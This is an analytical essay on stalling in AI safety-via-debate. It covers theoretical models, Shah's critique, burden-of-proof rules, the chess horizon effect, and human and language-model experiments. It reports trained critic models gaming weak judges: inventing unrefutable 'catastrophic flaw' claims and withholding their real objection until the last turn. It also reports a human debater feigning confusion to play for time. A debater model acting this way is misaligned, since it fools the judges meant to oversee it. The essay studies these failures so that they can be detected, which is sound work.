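A large $\delta$ is bad because the truth can't be close to both ends of a wide range. The worst error under optimal play is at least $\delta/2$, and equals $\delta/2$ only when the truth is the midpoint, $(L+H)/2$. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign by mistake.) In the debate with twenty problems, $L = 0$ and $H = 0.5$, so the worst error must be at least 0.25. It is actually 1, because the truth is 1 and 0 is among the best answers. In the exclusive-or debate where the judge keeps switching between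 near certainties, the range runs from 0 to 1.

Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest running the debate in both orders. If reversing the order changes the payoffs significantly, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. This test is attractive because it does not require anyone to know the right answer, and debates are usually held because the right answer is unknown.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. In the conjunction example, the judge finishes at 0 in both orders, so $\delta = 0$, yet the error is 1. The same is true of the four-round Bali debate, where Bob has too few turns to answer three problems whether he speaks first or last. Reversing the order can expose a stall that depends on a last-minute surprise, but it misses one that takes too much work to answer.

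Human judges could make the result even less clear. Kovařík and Carey note that some real debates may favour the first speaker, who gets to frame the question. In an experiment, that advantage could partly cancel the advantage of speaking last, leaving a small difference between the two speaking orders in a debate that is going badly.

### Would better rules remove the problem?

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on the paper that the failures it describes come from the rules of feature debate. Its debaters can't break a question into smaller ones or challenge each other to answer a new question. The judge learns only from the evidence that fits into the transcript. Shah thinks the judge therefore loses the benefit that unexplored branches provide in Irving and colleagues' version of debate. He estimates that with a fast algorithm as the judge, feature debate could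 solve only problems in P, the class that a fast algorithm can solve, instead of those in PSPACE.

His remedy is to allow challenges. In the conjunction example, Bob would ask Alice to name a feature that isn't 1, and the judge could check whichever one she named and find that she was wrong. Against the stalling function, Bob would make her say which of the problems has no fix, and then refute only that one. In the numerical case he would need two replies instead of six, however many problems Alice raised.

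Shah was less troubled by exclusive-or questions that resist being broken down. The judge starts and ends at 0.5, so the debate neither helps nor misleads the judge. In a debate in ordinary language, he would hope the judge answers that the debate is too short to provide evidence either way. He would judge debate by whether it makes the judge's beliefs more accurate. Stalling is the more serious failure by that standard, because in the four-round Bali debate it moves the judge from 0.5 to 0 when the truth is 1.

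He also pointed out that a reasonable judge should be surprised in a very surprising world, which weakens the stalling example too. If each problem and each part of a fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance and all nine are independent, the probability of a world in which Alice can stall three times is $10^{-27}$. Kovařík replied that a judge with mistaken expectations could have the same trouble in typical worlds. For instance, the judge may believe that hardly any obstacles to a holiday have solutions when most do. Shah answered that any method of aligning AI has to assume that the information people provide is correct to some degree. That is fair, but stalling needs only a judge who tends to underestimate how often an objection has a good reply.

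Kovařík conceded the main point, agreeing that the specific examples disappear once debaters can challenge each other's claims. He and Carey had meant the examples to show how general difficulties appear in a toy model, and he expected similar difficulties to take other forms under other rules. He suggested that, for any judge and any set of rules, there is a limit to how far a debater can take the judge beyond what they already understand. A debater could not persuade the judge of a claim that needs more supporting argument than that limit allows. Kovařík could not say what an example would look like without a specific design to examine. Shah broadly agreed.

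Shah's objection shows that $K + dk$ doesn't predict how many turns Bob needs in a debate with challenges, because he needs that many only if he has to answer everything Alice could raise. But challenges remove $d$ more reliably than they remove $k$. Suppose the reply to a single objection is one explanation that takes twenty turns, and the judge can't assess any part of it separately. Bob then needs twenty turns even if Alice has to choose her best objection.

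Kovařík's expectation is vaguer and therefore harder to test, but a debate of fixed length seems unlikely to avoid some limit of this kind. Shah gave one for the conjunction. If the debaters repeatedly halve the part in dispute, $N$ rounds can handle about $2^N$ features (1,024 for ten rounds), and the method fails beyond that. He considered this acceptable because, at that size, even an exponentially large tree of limited reasoners could not find the answer. He suggested that if people needed more power, they could repeat the debate procedure to build stronger debaters. Another candidate is the subject of Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*.

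Some debate designs don't include challenges. In one that Anthropic described in the autumn of 2023, the debate is a single running transcript, and the judge considers the whole argument instead of being asked to focus on one decisive point. The researchers expected this design to be less brittle, but thought some questions would take enormous resources to resolve and others might be impossible. The arithmetic of feature debate fits this design fairly well, because an objection counts against Bob until he answers it. As a partial defence, the judge trains on questions whose answers the experimenters know, so it might learn how often an alarming objection turns out to have a reply.

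Kovařík also concluded from his limit that if some questions are too difficult to explain in the time available, it matters whether an honest debater can convince the judge of this. In the four-round Bali debate, Bob could truthfully say that he needs ten turns, but a losing Alice could say the same.

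## When the dispute is longer than the debate

Irving and colleagues describe a way to test a claim of this kind when the debate is about a game. Suppose the question is which side would win from a certain position with perfect play. The debate allows 100 statements, each one move by one player. Bob will win in the end, but Alice thinks she can survive for more than 100 moves, so she opens by saying, "This game will go on too long to resolve in 100 steps."

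They then play the game. Bob tries to win quickly and Alice tries to delay her loss. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that her claim was false; otherwise, she has shown that it was true.

Alice's delay is honest evidence here, because the debaters disagree about how long she can hold out. If she had claimed that Bob could not win at all, she would have played the same moves to stall, hoping that the judge would mistake survival for a sound position. The judge has to know what Alice claimed, because the moves are the same in both cases.

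The test works because the judge can check Alice's claim about length within the move limit, even when the game itself would run longer. Let $T$ be the number of moves Bob needs to force a win. Alice claims that $T > 100$, and by move 100 Bob has either won or he hasn't. The judge doesn't need to know whether $T$ is 130 or 13,000. But Bob has to play well, because if he misses a win in 80 moves and Alice hasn't lost by move 100, the judge wrongly concludes that the question was too long for the debate.

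### Proving that an answer is out of reach

Irving and colleagues illustrate the test with two small games. One player, Max, wants the game to end on a high number, and the other, Min, wants a low one. Max first goes left or right, and Min replies. One of Min's replies gives Max a third move. The value of the game, $V$, is the number they reach if both play perfectly. The debate is about whether $V$ is at most 4, and it lasts only two moves.

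| Max's first move | Min's choices in the first game | Min's choices in the second game |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 or 2 | 7 or 2 |
| Right | 4, or let Max pick 5 or 1 | 10, or let Max pick 5 or 1 |

In the first game, $V$ is 4. Min answers left with 2 and right with 4, so he can always prove within two moves that $V$ is at most 4. One path in the game is too long for the debate, but Max can't use it to claim not to know $V$, because Min never has to take it.

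The second game has a 10 in place of the 4, which raises $V$ to 5. Max goes right. Min could end the game on 10, but that would refute his own claim, so he gives Max the third move and the debate reaches its move limit. Max has proved that two moves aren't enough to settle the question.

He hasn't proved that $V$ is above 4. If the 5 were a 3, $V$ would be 3 and Min would be right, but the two-move debate would go the same way.

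A debater who pleads ignorance therefore has to show more than that a long line of play exists. Professional Go games very rarely last more than 400 moves, though Irving and colleagues mention artificial games that last over $10^{47}$ moves. A losing player can't use those games as proof that the result is open, because the opponent can win without entering them.

### Who should win an unfinished debate

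Now suppose that Bob can force a win in 130 moves and the limit is again 100, but neither player says "I don't know." Bob says he can force a win, and Alice says he can't. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If Alice doesn't try to delay, Bob wins within the limit and she scores −1. If she delays as long as she can, the game is unfinished at move 100 and her score depends on the default verdict.

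| Default verdict at move 100 | Alice's average score if she delays |
|---|---|
| The judge's current leaning, with a 60 per cent chance of favouring her | 0.2 |
| "Unresolved", scored as a draw | 0 |
| A loss for Bob, who has to prove that he can win | 1 |
| A loss for Alice, who has to prove that he can't | −1 |

If the judge's leaning at move 100 decides the winner, delay helps whoever will look better at that point, which here may be Alice. In another position, Bob might be a few pieces ahead with no way to win, and then he would try to reach the limit. The rule also distorts how both of them play. Bob, for example, has reason to give up a slow, certain win for a showy advantage that peaks at move 100. The judge's leaning can also be badly wrong. In Kovařík and Carey's model, a judge could be certain of the wrong answer when the debate was one round too short.

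"Unresolved" is an accurate verdict on a 130-move win, but scoring it as a draw still rewards Alice for delaying. It also gives her no reason to answer correctly in the first place, because she could have expected no better than a draw if she had agreed with Bob.

Irving and colleagues' proposal avoids this by having the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. If Alice says that the game is too long to settle in 100 moves, she scores 1 if Bob needs 130 moves and −1 if he needs only 80, so delay helps her only when her claim is true. If Bob needs 130 moves but insists that he can prove a win within 100, he loses, even though he is right about who would eventually win. He would have done better to agree that 100 moves were too few.

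The third option is to place the burden of proof on one debater. If Bob bears it, Alice can win with a false answer by surviving to move 100. If Alice bears it, she gains nothing by delaying, and Bob, who is right in this game, wins. But the judge doesn't know that Bob has a forced win. If he had none, the same rule would let him win by avoiding defeat until the limit, since surviving 100 moves wouldn't prove that Alice could survive forever.

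It seems more natural to put the burden on Bob. A forced win ends at some move, so he can demonstrate it, whereas no final move demonstrates that a player can never win. The verdict against him is then correct if it means that he has not shown a win within 100 moves, but false if the developers record it as the answer to the original question.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) assign a different burden, this time to the debater who designs the argument. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob either disputes one of them or objects that her argument depends too delicately on its parts. If he disputes a sub-claim, they repeat the process on it. After a fixed number of levels, the judge rules directly on the sub-claim that remains, so every debate produces a verdict.

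In their example, Alice's claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it. Suppose she says two-thirds do, when in fact most don't. She must then be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks one paper at random from her two-thirds, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. But if she says 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the rules, Alice loses if Bob points this out.

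Alice therefore can't win by choosing an argument too delicate to check in the time available. She also loses if exactly 50 papers do support her and she has no sturdier argument, much as Bob can lose a game he could have won in 130 moves.

Li and colleagues' fixed depth also has drawbacks. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of following the error at each level, he has a one-in-64 chance of catching it in a three-level debate, and he would need 191 debates to raise that to 95 per cent. This is still far less work than checking the whole tree, which would have about 970,000 sub-claims at the third level if each claim had 99 parts. The guarantee also depends on the judge being able to decide the final sub-claim. If the dispute needs a fourth level, the judge has to guess.

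### When pleading ignorance always works

Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can be certain of anything. Their safeguard is to make the debater justify that claim. In the holiday debate, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge can weigh without also having to weigh an advantage of Alaska that can't be compared with it.

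Developers can only partly check whether they have the balance right. If debaters pleaded ignorance on nine questions out of ten, anyone could see that the method was failing. It is harder to notice the opposite mistake, when Alice confidently answers a question that the debate is too short to settle and Bob fails to convince the judge that she should have pleaded ignorance.

A game also limits how Alice can delay, because her moves have to be legal and everyone can recognise a win. In an ordinary argument, she can claim that the answer is unknown, then keep it from being settled by asking for definitions and raising new objections until the debate reaches its limit. Unless the judge can discount those moves, her lasting 100 statements shows very little.

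This problem is more serious if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* originally argued that a particular scoring rule was important for keeping a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but its author withdrew the argument after a discussion with Rohin Shah. If convincing dishonest replies never ran out, a human judge could not tell whether the debaters had settled into honest or dishonest play. Shah suggested that debate has to assume these replies sometimes run out. The author preferred the weaker assumption that they may always exist but are harder to find during training.

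A longer limit can help Bob under Shah's assumption, because Alice eventually runs out of convincing things to say. If that assumption is false, Bob may be no closer to finishing after 1,000 statements than after 100.

### What more rounds buy in theory

Complexity theory describes more exactly what a longer limit achieves. If the judge is a fast algorithm, one statement is enough to solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Each further statement lets debate solve problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes.

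If debates have a fixed number of statements $n$, however large the question, debate can solve problems up to level $n$ of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as its square, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, which contains every level of the hierarchy.

Irving and colleagues give turn-limited Go as an example of a problem in PSPACE. A full-sized board has 361 points, so a limit equal to the square of that number would allow 130,321 moves. Without a limit, the problem would also include artificial games of $10^{47}$ moves.

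The hierarchy suggests that no fixed limit is long enough for every problem. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved it, that each level contains problems that the level below does not. If they are right, a fast judge can decide some problems after 130 statements but not after 100. Raising the limit to 130 would still leave other problems that need 160.

Whether stalling would win those debates depends on the default verdict. The PSPACE result doesn't show that stalling fails, because it allows enough statements to settle each problem and so doesn't address unfinished debates. The complexity classes describe how the required number of statements grows as questions get larger, so a developer can't use them to determine whether 100 moves are enough for a particular game.

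Even an easy question can require a minimum number of rounds. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters arguing about the mean of a large data set would naturally divide the data into smaller and smaller groups until one record remains. A million records take about 20 halvings, so if the debate allowed fewer rounds, the judge would again need a default verdict.

Developers might be more willing to allow long debates if the judge didn't have to read all of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) separates the length of the debate from the number of bits the judge reads. One of its proofs works as follows for a calculation made of about a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob either accepts them all or points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, then checks Alice's result for that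 operation against its two inputs. The judge reads only 23 bits, although Alice has written about a million.

More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge can reach a verdict by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. They also show that the rules can omit any round that the judge would never read, whatever the debaters did, without changing which side can force a win. A staller therefore gains nothing by padding such rounds. But the theory assumes debaters with unlimited ability and a precise rule for what the judge reads. It also assumes that the number of rounds, which both sides know in advance, is sufficient, because it defines a valid debate as one in which the honest side can always force the right verdict.

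### The horizon effect

Chess programmers met a related problem decades earlier. A program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the resulting positions, for example by counting the pieces. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named the errors this causes the horizon effect. The program chooses moves that delay an unavoidable loss beyond the depth of its search, because it then scores the position as if the loss would never happen.

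UC Irvine's *Which nodes to search?* (1997), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a chess program that searches seven levels deep and has a knight trapped in a corner. With good play, the opponent will capture the knight within those seven levels. If the program sacrifices a pawn elsewhere, the capture happens one move later and falls outside the search. The search now shows the loss of a pawn instead of a knight, so the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn it faces the same choice and gives up another. A knight is usually counted as worth three pawns, so after four such sacrifices the program has lost more than the knight's value, and it will still lose the knight.

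The standard remedy is quiescence search. When the program reaches its normal depth, it continues through any captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is quiet enough to score. The programmer must also make sure this extra search ends. One method in the UC Irvine notes gives each line an allowance. Each level uses 24 units, and an interesting move gives back fewer than 24, so the allowance eventually runs out.

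Searching captures isn't always enough. In his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), Berliner describes a position in which Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. The program searches three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and then examines captures. If the bishop retreats at once, the search finds the pawn advance that traps it. The program therefore chooses a line in which White first attacks a knight with a pawn, Black takes the pawn, and the bishop retreats on the third half-move. No capture then wins the bishop, so the program rates it as safe, but Black can still trap it by advancing the other pawn. When the search on the next turn finds this threat, the program may give up a rook for a bishop, which again pushes the threat beyond the search. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, turning a good position into a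 hopeless one.

Some programmers extended the most promising line by another two half-moves, which would have prevented this mistake. Berliner objected that the extension could still miss threats that took longer to carry out, so moving the horizon was not an adequate solution. He proposed applying the same rules in the main search and the quiescence search, or recording each danger the program found and checking at the end whether it had really gone away.

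Berliner also found that programs chose lines of play in which an apparent gain came right at the end of the search. In one of his examples, White exchanges pawns and rooks so that a knight reaches a strong central square on the fifth and last half-move of the search. Black can drive the knight away immediately afterwards. Alice does much the same when she saves the passport objection for the final statement of the holiday debate.

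The parallel with stalling is close when the judge's current leaning decides an unfinished debate. The chess program's score and the judge's leaning both depend on an arbitrary stopping point, and both can fail to reflect what would happen one move later. But a chess game continues after the search stops, so the program eventually loses the knight and has wasted its pawns. A debate ends at the limit, so if Alice delays Bob's refutation past that point, he never delivers it. Delaying can therefore win the debate for her, even though it would be a blunder for the chess program.

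The chess remedy is also harder to apply to an argument. A program can list every capture, but a judge has no comparable test for whether a dispute is settled. If the judge continued the debate only while an objection was waiting for a reply, they might stop while Bob was still preparing a refutation, just as the captures-only search missed the threat to the bishop. If the judge continued as long as anything seemed unsettled, a losing debater would have a reason to keep raising objections.

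## What experiments show about delay and debate length

The most direct evidence of stalling comes from debates between people. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had human debaters stand in for AI systems and argue about physics in front of a judge who found the questions confusing (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, 2020). In one exchange, a debater defending a wrong answer pretended not to understand a question "in order to play for time".

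### The OpenAI debates of 2019

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. In one problem, the reader has to predict what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly throughout for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one.

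The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The early debates, in which the debaters wrote whatever they liked in short statements, fell well short of this. The results were still unreliable when the team used clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and who spent about an hour on a debate.

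In the exchange about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after an iceberg melted if the iceberg had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant, then asked why the honest debater gave the same answer for two objects of different densities. Barnes and colleagues explain that the dishonest debater did not want to answer and hoped to take control of the conversation.

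Nothing in that reply is false, and the request for clarification looks reasonable, since an unevenly frozen iceberg might not have the same overall density as before. A judge reading the transcript could easily take the request for an honest attempt to be precise. The team ran most of its debates internally, which probably explains how it knew the debater's motive.

The reply also forces the honest debater to restate the original question and either answer the new one or explain why it doesn't matter. Meanwhile, nobody examines the weak point in the wrong answer.

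Barnes and colleagues concluded that free-form debate did not reliably favor honest debaters. Dishonest debaters could ignore a question or complain that it was badly specified, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Both sides often repeated their most persuasive point in slightly different words. In response, the team adopted structured rules, but it still listed delaying the debate and creating confusion among the strategies that might defeat those rules.

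This is good evidence that a person with a losing case will think of stalling. It is much weaker evidence of how well stalling works, because Barnes and colleagues give one annotated example and don't count how often debaters stalled or how often they won by doing so. The team also wanted rules that would withstand the most devious tactics its debaters could invent, so the debaters may have stalled more than a model would without that encouragement.

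### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Researchers then turned to questions about long texts, where it is easy to give the debaters information that the judge lacks. Much of this work used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions. According to Kenton and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues (2022) tried debates of one and two turns between people and found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4 debaters.

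We can't conclude from this comparison that the earlier debates were simply too short, because the experiments also differed in what the participants could read. Michael and colleagues gave the whole passage to the debaters but not to the judge, so a debater could settle a dispute by producing the right piece of evidence.

The experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge asks questions. Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), used language models instead of people. Debate helped weaker judges, and helped them more when the researchers selected for persuasive debaters. Kenton and colleagues, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. *Debate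 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller in that study. When the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

These results concern whether debate helps at all. Experiments with trained debaters also offer a little indirect evidence about stalling, because training could teach a model to avoid refutation. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a Llama model on QuALITY debates, assigning it the wrong answer half the time. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explained that they first had to train a better-calibrated judge, because about 90 per cent of the time the AI judge in previous work had believed whichever consultant it heard. With the new judge, debate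 was the only method under which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

If the model had mainly learned to keep the judge from hearing refutations, the judge's accuracy should have fallen as the model improved. But accuracy is averaged over many debates, so a debater that stalled successfully in one debate out of thirty would hardly affect it.

### What an extra round does

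Two experiments from 2026 added turns one at a time. In one, a Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training with a critic raised the best accuracy on unseen problems from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

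Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, found something similar without training a model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to a problem, then favoured the ones the judge rated most highly. This technique, called best-of-N sampling, imitates some of the pressure of training. The group tried it on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the loss in accuracy, and a rebuttal improved accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on the visual puzzles. It did harm on the proofs, where the proposer persuaded the judge more often and the selected proofs were correct less often.

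Any improvement from debate might have come from the extra text rather than the opponent. Arcadia Alignment tested this by giving a lone proposer extra room to think, equal in length to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

In both experiments, however, each new turn also changes who speaks last. The critic has the last word after two turns and the proposer has it after three. The poor results on proofs would make sense if the last word helped wrong proposals, but the judge may also have been bad at assessing rebuttals of formal proofs. Comparing two turns with four, and three with five, would separate the effect of length from the effect of having the last word.

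Cost is one reason nobody in this group went that far. For each problem, Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model requests and cost roughly $500. Another turn with 20 replies to each rebuttal would have needed a million more requests.

Longer debates are more common in a different line of research, where several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The models cooperate, and no judge rewards one for beating the others. *When Order Matters* (2026) includes a pilot test with three models on 50 difficult science questions. Accuracy improved little after the fourth round, and the models' rate of unanimous agreement levelled off at about the same point. Unanimity could therefore serve as a signal to stop when models cooperate, but not in a debate with a winner and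 a loser, because the losing side has no reason to agree.

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) reports another cooperative experiment, which tested Llama 3 and Gemma 2 with one to five rounds of feedback. The final answers were most accurate, at 79.7 per cent, after one round. Llama 3 did worse in longer discussions, mainly because it fell into "dead loops" in which the conversation stopped making progress.

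A dead loop might look just like stalling, but Llama 3 had nothing to gain from delay because the models were cooperating. So a researcher who finds a debater repeating itself can't assume that it has learned to stall, since it may just have run out of things to say.

### Who speaks second

The OpenAI team worried that one debater might benefit from moving first or last, so its later rules had both debaters write at the same time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with taking turns. The study mainly tested whether models argue better for positions they believe, using 145 questions of moral judgement or opinion. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

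In every debate, each side had three turns of about 200 words. In the simultaneous version, neither debater could see what the other was writing in the current round. In the sequential version, the second debater read the first debater's new statement before replying.

The sequential version gives the second debater two advantages. She can reply to all three of her opponent's statements, while her opponent can reply to only two of hers. Her opponent also cannot answer her last statement. The experiment does not separate these advantages, so even if the second debater clearly did better, that would not show that having the last word was the reason.

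In sequential debates, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pair met 290 times. If speaking order made no difference and the debates were independent, the second speaker would win more than 162 of them only about 2 per cent of the time.

But the design allows another explanation. The first speaker in each sequential debate chose which side to defend, and the second speaker got the other side. The researchers then reversed the roles and ran the debate again. If both models chose answer X when speaking first, the second speaker would defend answer Y in both debates, and a judge who simply preferred Y would pick the second speaker both times.

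If the two models shared a belief, the second speaker may often have had the easier side. Before choosing a side, each model read a description of a judge whose opinions clashed with its own, and it frequently switched sides to suit that judge. The actual judge had no such opinions, because the researchers had told it to be objective. The first speaker therefore often defended a position it didn't believe and left the one it did believe to its opponent. Carro and colleagues found that models argued more persuasively for what they believed.

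Their simultaneous debates avoided this by having each model argue both sides. The difference between the formats may therefore reflect the choice of side as well as the order of speaking. An experimenter could separate these effects by running four sequential debates on every question, with each model defending each side once as first speaker and once as second.

*When Order Matters* describes the opposite bias, in favour of the first speaker, in cooperative discussions where the models speak in turn. A model that is trying to agree may settle on the first answer it reads, whereas a judge choosing between opponents may remember the latest objection. Experimenters who reverse the order to check a debate, as Kovařík and Carey suggest, could therefore find an advantage for either the first or the last speaker.

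The 2025 experiment could not show whether speaking second made the verdicts less accurate, because its questions had no agreed answers. Carro and colleagues used questions with known answers in their 2026 experiment, but by then they had switched to simultaneous turns to avoid bias from speaking order. Debate had helped the human judges, but questioning a lone consultant did not, and their accuracy went from 51 to 49 per cent. This comparison concerns the effect of having an opponent. It does not show whether a fourth turn would have helped, because every debate had three turns a side.

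### What trained debaters have learned

A model that is only instructed to win a debate may never learn that stalling helps it win. Stalling should be more likely to appear in models trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Debaters trained this way did learn to exploit their judges, but mostly by means other than stalling.

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic learned to write in bold and capital letters and to insist that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw nobody could refute. Without the word limit, the accuracy of the solutions collapsed during training. The researchers attribute part of the critic's advantage to reading the finished solution first, which lets it adapt its attack.

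The number of turns was fixed, so padding a critique took no turn away from the proposer and was not stalling. Padding would become stalling if the debaters shared a word limit, or if the judge had to stop reading after ten minutes. In any case, the three-turn version gave a losing debater very little opportunity to delay.

A closer example is concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues mention. Wells and colleagues also trained models to debate mathematics problems and found that the critic won with spurious objections. In a version with four turns, the critic wrote second and fourth, and the proposer could reply only in between. The critic learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, and then to declare it wrong in its last, which the proposer could not answer.

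The proposer had used its only reply on a critique that contained no objection. Like saving the passport problem for the end of the holiday debate, this fits the definition of stalling, because the critic's first turn served to prevent the proposer from answering its real attack. The judge, a small Llama model, increasingly rejected correct solutions as training went on.

How much the delay contributed is less clear. In the two-turn version, where there was nothing to delay, the critic also learned to make harsh, empty criticisms. The weak judge may have been swayed by the tone of the final attack, regardless of what came before it. The example also comes from preliminary runs with one random seed, so another run might have produced different behavior. The proposer's solutions kept getting more accurate even as the judge's verdicts got worse.

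The table separates the experiments that observed delay from those that bear only on length or order.

| Experiment | Debaters | What the researchers varied | Evidence of stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | People | The rules, informally | One debater played for time; no frequencies |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | Four language models, no debate training | Sequential or simultaneous turns | Not measured |
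| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, no debate training | Judges and voting methods | Not measured |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini model, trained to debate | One to three turns, word limits, strength of judge | Not measured |
| Arcadia Alignment | Claude Sonnet 4.6, best-of-N | One to three turns | Not measured |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen model, trained to debate | Two or four turns | Critic withheld its attack until the last turn |
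| *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* | Llama 3 and Gemma 2, cooperating | One to five rounds | Loops, with no reward for delay |

So a trained model has learned to withhold an objection until its opponent could no longer answer it. But none of these experiments shows a trained model dodging a question whose answer would have hurt its case and filling the time with something else, as the debater in the iceberg exchange did. Most could not have shown this, because their debates ended after two or three turns and nobody recorded whether a refutation was under way.

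### How to test for stalling

A proper test would need disputes in which the experimenter knows how long the refutation takes, such as disputes over a proof with one planted error. Suppose Bob needs four turns to explain the mistake in step 17 when Alice doesn't try to obstruct him. If he loses with a limit of three turns, the debate was too short. If he loses with a limit of six, something used up at least three of his turns, and Alice's replies are the most likely cause.

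The experimenter would then replay the debate with one of those replies replaced. For example, Alice's request for a definition might become a bare statement that she stands by her proof, and Bob would continue from there. If Bob now finishes in time, he lost the original debate because of the request. Alice may still have asked it honestly, so the experimenter should also run this test on honest debaters' replies to learn how often innocent questions have that effect.

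Varying the default verdict can help distinguish deliberate stalling from confusion. One group of debaters could argue under a rule that favours Alice when the debate reaches its limit, and another under a rule that favours Bob. A debater that stalls on purpose should delay when the rule favours it and hurry when the rule favours its opponent. One that has fallen into a loop, like Llama 3, would probably repeat itself under both rules.

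Experiments should also vary the turn limit and what the debaters know about it. If Alice begins to ask for definitions only when she knows that two turns remain, she is probably timing her requests to the limit. Another version could let the judge decide when to stop. This would test whether judges stop too early because a confident debater has told them that the matter is settled, which the experiments with fixed turns can't do.

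For each debate, the researchers would record the judge's opinion after every turn, along with how much of Bob's refutation was still missing. They would also let the debaters continue after the official verdict and ask a new judge to read the longer version. If many verdicts changed once the refutation was complete, the length limit had been deciding debates. The researchers could also use these records to estimate how often the exchange fails to finish and how often the default verdict then favours the staller, which determine whether stalling benefits a losing debater.

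To find out whether models learn to stall, researchers could train copies of one model under different length limits and default verdicts, and test them at intervals. If models do learn it, stalling should become more common only in the copies whose rules reward it. People who don't know which copy they are reading, or which side is right, could label the evasive replies.

Detecting a small effect takes many debates. If stalling raised the dishonest side's share of wins from 20 to 25 per cent, an experimenter would need about 1,100 debates with stalling and 1,100 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At ten turns each, that is 22,000 requests to the debating models, fewer than half the number Arcadia Alignment used on a single problem. Repeating the training under several sets of rules would take far more resources, but researchers could easily run a first test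 on existing models.

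## Rules that force a debater to answer

The debater who stalled in the iceberg exchange answered a question with more questions, which was allowed because debaters could write whatever they liked. Researchers have proposed several rules that restrict what counts as an answer. Each prevents some kinds of delay but not others.

### Commitment

A commitment rule holds debaters to the claims they have made. Without one, Alice can delay a debate about where to travel for as long as she can think of new destinations. When Bob refutes Alaska, she proposes Hawaii, and when he refutes Hawaii, she proposes Norway. If the debate ends before he refutes Norway, she still has an unrefuted answer. Under the rule that Irving and colleagues propose, she loses as soon as she gives up Alaska.

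Their experiment with handwritten digits offers some early evidence for the rule. In one version, the dishonest debater named a wrong digit at the start. In another, it named nothing and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so if the honest debater's pixels ruled out an 8, it could try to make the picture look like a 3 instead. The table shows how often the honest debater won in each version.

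| Pixels revealed | Who moved last | Wrong digit left open | Wrong digit fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Dishonest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Honest debater | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average of both orders | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Dishonest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average of both orders | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving last. With four pixels, moving last helped the honest debater by about 17 percentage points when the liar did not have to commit to a specific false claim, and by about 3 when the liar did. This makes sense, because the last move is most useful to a debater who can still adapt the claim to everything the opponent has revealed.

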